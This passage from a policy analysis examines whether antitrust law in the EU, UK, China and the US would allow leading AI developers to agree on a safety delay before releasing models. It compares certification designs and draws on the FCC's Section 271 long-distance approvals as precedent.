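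The UK's Competition Act 1998 contains a similar ban and the same four conditions. Since 2025 it has covered agreements with immediate, substantial and foreseeable effects in the UK, even if the companies implement them elsewhere. The maximum fine is 10% of worldwide turnover, and companies may also have to pay damages (Osborne Clarke, *CMA trains crosshairs on pricing algorithms and AI agents in the UK*, 2026). The developer in the example could therefore face two separate fines of up to $3 billion each.

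British courts can also imprison individuals for up to five years for agreeing to limit supply. Executives do not commit that offense if they arrange to publish the details of the agreement before it begins. A secret notice under the CATS Act would not count as publication.

UK ministers, unlike the European Commission, can exclude agreements from the ban on anticompetitive agreements for exceptional and compelling reasons of public policy. In 2020 they did this for supermarkets that needed to coordinate supplies during the pandemic. The British government could therefore give an agreement to delay AI development something close to an American exemption, if ministers were convinced of the danger.

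China's Anti-Monopoly Law covers conduct abroad that restricts competition in the Chinese market. It prohibits competitors from agreeing to limit output or to restrict the development of new technology or products, with fines of 1% to 10% of the previous year's sales. It exempts agreements that serve the public interest if the companies prove that consumers share the benefits and that the agreement does not severely restrict competition.

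The legal risk looks smaller in China than in Europe, because the leading American developers do not officially offer their models in mainland China. The best-known Chinese fines have also been a percentage of sales in China, not worldwide. But Google has other business there, and China opened an antitrust investigation of it in February 2025, just as new American tariffs took effect. China reportedly dropped the investigation that September during trade talks. It could investigate a delay agreement to gain similar leverage.

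### What Brussels and London have said

Neither authority has said publicly whether a coordinated delay would be legal. In September 2026 Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier was unaware of any approach from Anthropic about its slowdown proposal, according to *AB güvenlik standartlarından taviz vermiyor* in the Turkish magazine Ekonomist. He said that the EU was enforcing its binding AI Act and had sent companies its first requests for information, and that the EU's cybersecurity agency could already test most of the advanced models. Such tests could give the Commission its own evidence about a claimed danger.

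Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition commissioner, has sounded less receptive to cooperation. *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* (Perlman, 2026) reported her view that competition reduces AI risk on September 17, five days after Amodei's essay. In March she had said that the Commission was examining the whole AI supply chain, including the underlying models, according to Investor.bg's *Антимонополните органи на ЕС проучват „цялата“ AI дейност на Big Tech*. She would need a lot of persuading that three leading firms should suspend competition.

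The European Commission can give firms informal guidance. In July 2025 it told a group of carmakers that their plan to negotiate patent licenses together complied with competition law under certain conditions (ip fray's *EU Commission issues comfort letter to automotive licensing negotiation group* (2025)). Germany's competition authority had cleared a similar group a year earlier. The Commission can also move quickly in an emergency. In April 2020, only weeks after the pandemic reached Europe, it gave makers of generic drugs a comfort letter for coordinating the supply of hospital medicines. These letters do not bind national courts, and the drug makers were trying to increase supply rather than restrict it.

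The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) does not appear to have addressed AI safety agreements. The CMA's *AI and collusion* (2026) discusses how algorithms might help companies collude. The CMA has been more welcoming to cooperation in other areas. In March 2026 it published guidance on how universities can work together legally, according to Osborne Clarke's *Competition* (2026), and in a letter about television it promised to do more to enable "legitimate, pro-growth collaborations". An agreement to postpone products would be hard to describe as pro-growth. The CMA already offers informal advice on environmental agreements, and developers could ask it to do the same for AI safety.

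### Which US agency could win parallel clearance?

The Antitrust Division and the FTC have the best connections to foreign competition authorities. Under a 1991 agreement, they and the European Commission notify each other of cases that affect the other's interests. They often review the same mergers in parallel, and companies can sign waivers that let the authorities compare confidential evidence. An American antitrust official could show European counterparts the estimated harm to customers in a form they already use. If Congress also required a finding that no less restrictive agreement would work, as section 708 does, the reasoning behind that finding would help the developers meet the indispensability test.

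Cooperation between competition authorities does not guarantee that they will reach the same decision. In July 2024 both US antitrust agencies, the European Commission and the UK's CMA issued joint principles on competition in AI, but they reaffirmed that each would make its own decisions (Agence Europe's *European, British and American authorities are adopting a common position*). The Federal Maritime Commission hosted its European and Chinese counterparts in Washington in 2013 to discuss shipping alliances, and China still blocked the P3 alliance. The EU and the UK signed a competition cooperation agreement in February 2026, so if developers approach one, the other may learn of it.

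Commerce would have a harder time in Brussels. Secretary Lutnick pressed the EU to roll back its technology rules in return for a deal on steel and aluminum, and Ribera called the American approach "blackmail" (Kirkwood 2026, *Reviewing European Antitrust Activity in 2025*). If his department then asked her to accept a certificate for three American companies, she might see it as part of the same campaign. Commerce's testing center could still be useful in London. It has worked with the UK's AI Security Institute since 2024, and British experts could check its results themselves.

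A security agency would be the weakest advocate, because its main evidence might be classified. Britain might see some of it through its intelligence ties with the United States, but the European Commission probably would not, and China certainly would not. European courts are unlikely to accept a finding without seeing the evidence. In 2013 the Court of Justice struck down EU sanctions on a Saudi businessman, Yassin Kadi, because the authorities had produced no evidence for the allegations against him. Under Article 101(3) the developers would have to prove the benefits of the delay, and any staff cleared to read the intelligence could not disclose it to the Commission.

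## Could two agencies share the decision?

No single agency has all the skills that certification requires. CAISI can test AI models, which the Antitrust Division cannot do, but it has none of the Division's experience investigating cartels. Congress could give each agency part of the decision, but it would then have to settle what happens when they disagree.

### Three ways to divide the work

The simplest arrangement is consultation, in which one agency decides after asking another for advice. The deciding agency wins any disagreement, as the Transportation Department largely did in 2009 when it granted airlines antitrust immunity over the Justice Department's objections. A stricter version requires the deciding agency to give the advice special weight and explain its decision in writing, so a court can check whether it took the advice seriously.

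Under concurrence, both agencies must agree, so either one can prevent certification. The Commerce Department's export certificates work this way, because the Attorney General can block them. The three developers in the example agreement would have to persuade both agencies, while a competitor could stop them by persuading only one.

A third option is to split the finding so that each agency answers the question it understands best. CAISI would report on the danger, and the Antitrust Division or the FTC would report on the harm to competition. The two reports could not contradict each other, but someone would have to combine them.

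Congress could make each finding a separate pass-or-fail test, which would let either agency block an agreement. Suppose the law required at least a 5% chance of an attack and a cost of no more than $3 billion. In the break-even example, the attack would do $60 billion of damage. If the chance of that attack were 10%, a delay would avert $6 billion of harm on average. A delay that cost $4 billion would therefore be worth approving, but it would fail the cost test.

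A formula that compared averted harm with cost would approve that delay. Neither agency would have a veto, but in a close case either could decide the outcome by changing its own estimate. At a 6% chance, the delay averts $3.6 billion of harm, so an economist who raised the cost estimate from $3 billion to $4 billion would turn an approval into a refusal.

Congress could also give the final choice to a third party, such as a judge. Anthropic's draft federal AI bill does this for halting dangerous models. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), outside evaluators would report imminent dangers to the Commerce Department, which could halt a model only by persuading a federal judge in Washington. For antitrust exemptions, Congress would still have to write a rule for how the judge should weigh CAISI's evidence against an antitrust agency's.

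### Long-distance telephone service

The best American evidence about shared decisions comes from the telephone industry. A 1982 court order separated AT&T from the regional Bell companies, which ran most local telephone networks, and barred the Bells from selling long-distance service. Section 271 of the Telecommunications Act of 1996 allowed a Bell company to sell long-distance service in its home states once it had opened its local networks there to competitors. It had to satisfy a 14-point checklist, which included leasing its lines to competitors and letting customers keep their numbers when they switched companies.

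The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone service, had 90 days to approve or deny each application and had to consult the state's utility regulator and the Attorney General. Under section 271 of the U.S. Code's *Title 47—Telecommunications*, the Attorney General could apply "any standard the Attorney General considers appropriate". The FCC had to give the Attorney General's evaluation "substantial weight", but the evaluation had no "preclusive effect", so it did not bind the FCC. The Justice Department chose to ask whether a state's local markets were fully and irreversibly open to competition, a broader question than whether the company had met the checklist.

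Between June 1997 and October 1998, the FCC refused five long-distance applications from SBC in Oklahoma, Ameritech in Michigan, and BellSouth in South Carolina and, twice, in Louisiana. The Justice Department had recommended refusal each time, so these cases do not show how much its advice counted when the FCC disagreed. In the Michigan case, the Bell companies argued that the FCC had to give weight only to the department's views on long-distance competition, and the FCC rejected the argument, according to Channel Futures' *FCC Denies Ameritech's Long Distance Application, Establishes Road Map for Future Requests*. SBC challenged the Oklahoma refusal in court and lost.

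By September 1999 the FCC had approved nothing, and critics said the standard was too high. That month Marius Schwartz, an economist at the Antitrust Division, defended the standard in a speech, *Conditioning the Bells' Entry Into Long Distance* (Schwartz 1999). He argued that the agencies had to hold firm because companies would wait if they expected the standard to be lowered. He thought some Bells might have been willing to open their networks but held out because they believed they could win approval through lawsuits and by "pressuring the FCC and the DOJ". This was a conjecture by an official defending his own department's policy. But he also noted that the Bells had worked hardest to open their networks in the states where they most wanted to sell long-distance service, which suggests that the prospect of entry was changing their behavior.

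### New York, 1999

Bell Atlantic applied to sell long-distance service in New York on September 29, 1999. The Justice Department gave its evaluation on November 1, and for the first time its advice was mixed. It found that the company had removed most obstacles to local competition, but that competitors still had trouble leasing lines, including those for high-speed internet service. It also found that the company's system for handling competitors' orders relied too much on manual work. According to the department's *Justice Department Tells FCC That Bell Atlantic Resolved Most But Not All* (1999), the FCC could refuse the application or approve it on condition that Bell Atlantic fix the problems before it started selling.

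On December 22 all five FCC commissioners approved the application without making the company wait. AT&T and Covad, two competitors, asked a federal appeals court to suspend the approval, and the court ordered the Justice Department to comment.

In practice, the duty to give the Department of Justice's views "substantial weight" obliged the FCC to answer the department's objections but not to accept them. In its filing, the department said the FCC had left the dispute over high-speed lines unresolved. The FCC reasoned that these lines were a small share of orders and that it had never told companies what proof they needed, and it promised to demand separate proof from later applicants. The department said it could not conclude that the FCC had failed to give its views substantial weight. Sunderland reports in *FCC's Section 271 Approval Stands on Appeal* that the court later upheld the approval.

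The New York application was also stronger than the ones the FCC had refused from other states. New York's utility regulator had spent two and a half years reviewing and testing Bell Atlantic's systems, and it supported the application. The FCC's *Federal Communications Commission Authorizes Bell Atlantic to Provide Long Distance Service* (1999) credits open participation, independent testing of the ordering systems, clear performance measures, and penalties that would apply after approval. According to a Bell Atlantic count reported by Florida's utility regulator, the Florida PSC, competitors already served at least 1.1 million lines in New York.

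The equivalent for the example agreement would be a shared test that an outside laboratory had already run and smaller developers had had a chance to criticize. The reviewing agencies could then check that work instead of starting from nothing.

### After New York

The FCC never refused another application, and by December 2003 the Bells had permission to sell long-distance service in every state where they operated. The FCC's *BOC Authorization to Provide In-region, InterLATA Services Under Sections 271 and 272* lists 39 applications, of which the agency approved 25 and refused five. The companies withdrew the other nine, eight of them after the New York decision, but later won approval for every state involved.

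The withdrawals suggest that the review had not become entirely automatic, because a company that expected automatic approval would have had little reason to withdraw. Competitors suspected that it had become automatic, as the title of Channel Futures' *Rubber-Stamp Review* reflects. Abernathy (2003), in *Separate Statement of Commissioner Kathleen Q. Abernathy*, gave much of the credit to state regulators, whose hearings and plans for monitoring performance had laid the groundwork for the FCC's decisions.

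The withdrawals also made the 90-day limit less strict than it looked. SBC applied for Texas on January 10, 2000, withdrew on April 5, and filed again the same day. The FCC approved the second application on June 30, 172 days after SBC first applied. Developers who wanted to delay a model would not have time to start over this way.

Section 271 is better evidence about procedure than about the judgment an AI certifier would face. The FCC and the Justice Department both mainly judged competition, from the same kinds of evidence about orders and leased lines. Neither had to decide whether a safety benefit was worth a loss of competition. The Bells could also fix the problems reviewers criticized, but three developers seeking an exemption could not change an expert's low estimate of the chance of an attack.

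### The example agreement under five designs

Suppose a model crosses the agreement's threshold on March 1, and the three developers seek clearance the same day. Their 90-day delay would end on May 30. The table compares five procedures they might face. Only the section 708 procedure is law today. The CATS Act is a bill, and the other three designs assume that Congress would adapt existing procedures or write new ones. The 30-day limit for the split finding is hypothetical.

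| Design | Days to an answer | Vetoes | Who tests the risk claim | What the public sees | Who can sue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CATS Act notice | 0, because no approval is needed | 0 | Nobody beforehand; a court, if someone sues | Nothing | The Attorney General, for an injunction; customers, states and the FTC, against an exemption defense |
| Justice Department certification | 60–90, the current target for business review letters | 1 | The Antitrust Division, from the developers' evidence and any outside advice | The request and the answer, with sensitive parts removed | Challengers to the certificate, if Congress lets them |
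| Commerce, with the Attorney General's concurrence | 30–90 | 2 | CAISI | A notice within ten days | Anyone harmed, within 30 days; customers, for actual damages |
| Security agency sponsor, section 708 | No limit; almost 150 for the main pandemic agreement | 2 | The sponsor, partly from classified evidence | Meeting notices, partial transcripts and the Attorney General's finding | Customers and states, against a strong defense |
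| Split finding | 30, if Congress set that limit | 2, if both findings must be favorable | CAISI | Both findings, without details that would help attackers | Applicants and excluded rivals, if Congress lets them |

The developers could start the delay on March 1 only under the CATS Act, and no agency would have told them that the delay was legal. With a split finding, they would have an answer by March 31. The Justice Department would answer between April 30 and May 30, when most or all of the delay would be over. At the pace of the pandemic agreement, a security agency would finish in late July. Each developer could hold back its own model while waiting for an answer, but it could not rely on the others to do the same.

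The designs also produce different results when officials disagree. Suppose CAISI's testers think the danger is real, while the antitrust economists think the delay would do too much harm. Under the CATS Act, neither opinion would matter before the delay began. In the Justice Department design, the head of the Antitrust Division would choose between the two views. If Commerce needed the Attorney General's concurrence, the economists could block the exemption by persuading the Attorney General to refuse.

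Under section 708, the economists could stop the delay only by showing that a less restrictive agreement would work just as well, because the delay's cost alone would not be a reason to refuse. If the finding were split between two agencies with pass-or-fail tests, the economists' estimate of that cost would be enough to stop it.

### What sharing costs

A second agency need not add much delay if both work at the same time. The Department of Justice's *Evaluation Of Section 271 Applications* shows that the department usually sent its advice five or six weeks after a Bell company applied, well within the FCC's 90-day deadline. But the FCC used all 90 days for roughly three quarters of its approvals. If Congress gave two agencies 60 days, they would probably use most of that time.

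A second veto also stops good agreements along with bad ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that a single agency would approve a disguised cartel 30% of the time and a sound safety agreement 80% of the time. If two such agencies decided independently and both had to consent, their approval rates would be

30% × 30% = 9% for the cartel, and 80% × 80% = 64% for the sound agreement.

The second agency would block most of the cartels the first one missed, but also a fifth of the sound agreements the first one approved. Whether the second review is worthwhile depends on how many applicants are cartels and how much damage an attack would do.

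The protection would also be weaker than calculated, because the two agencies' decisions might not be independent. A White House that wanted a favor for one developer could call the heads of both. Even then, with two agencies, more officials would know about the call and could later testify about it.

Sharing can also make it hard to tell who is responsible for a mistake. In New York, the Justice Department advised that the FCC could properly refuse Bell Atlantic, but did not rule out approval by the end of the process. If competition in high-speed internet service had then collapsed, the department could have pointed to its warning and the FCC to the department's partial support. CAISI could hedge similarly by reporting that a model "may" help attackers. If the certifier then approved a needless delay, it would cite that report, and CAISI would reply that it had not recommended a delay.

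Finally, companies can concentrate their lobbying on whichever agency is easier to influence. This achieves little under consultation, because the adviser cannot decide the case, but it could be very effective under a split finding. A developer that could not change an economist's cost estimate might press CAISI, which relies on the developer's cooperation, for a more alarming report on the danger. A large customer that wanted the new models could press CAISI for a milder report.

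### Deadlines, silence and provisional clearance

A deadline works only if something happens when an agency misses it. Section 271 did not specify a consequence for missing its 90-day deadline. The FCC's list shows three decisions that took more than 90 days, but the Department of Justice's list gives later filing dates for two of them, which would put both decisions on the 90th day. The third, the refusal of BellSouth's second Louisiana application, appears to have come six days late.

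Congress could let an agency's silence count as an answer, as shipping law already does. Agreements among shipping lines normally take effect 45 days after filing unless the Federal Maritime Commission asks for more information, and the commission has to go to court to stop one. But treating silence as approval would let officials grant a controversial delay without signing anything, which would make the problem of blame worse.

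A missed deadline could have a different effect for each agency. If the second agency did not respond within, say, 14 days, the lead agency could proceed without it. The second agency could then no longer block an application by ignoring it, and the lead agency would still have to sign a decision and give its reasons. If the lead agency missed its own deadline, the developers could go ahead with the delay for a fixed period, perhaps 30 days, but would need written approval to continue it after that. This would limit the harm from a bad agreement that an overworked agency had failed to examine.

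The developers could also receive provisional clearance for sharing information only. From the day they applied, antitrust law would allow them to exchange test results, attack patterns and repair methods, and to discuss the terms of a delay with a government official present. Until the agencies decided, the developers could not agree to delay. If the agencies refused the delay, the earlier exchanges would stay protected, so a developer would risk little by warning the others early.

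This would cover the period when the example agreement is most exposed, between the discovery of a danger and the agencies' answer. It would also create an opportunity for collusion. Three developers who knew that all their new models had crossed the threshold could guess one another's release dates, and each might then delay its release without promising the others anything. Congress could require developers to send their release schedules only to the agencies, and could restore the 2015 cybersecurity law's exclusion of competitive planning, which the CATS Act omits. Neither rule would completely eliminate the risk, because developers could still infer from a test result roughly how close a model is to release.
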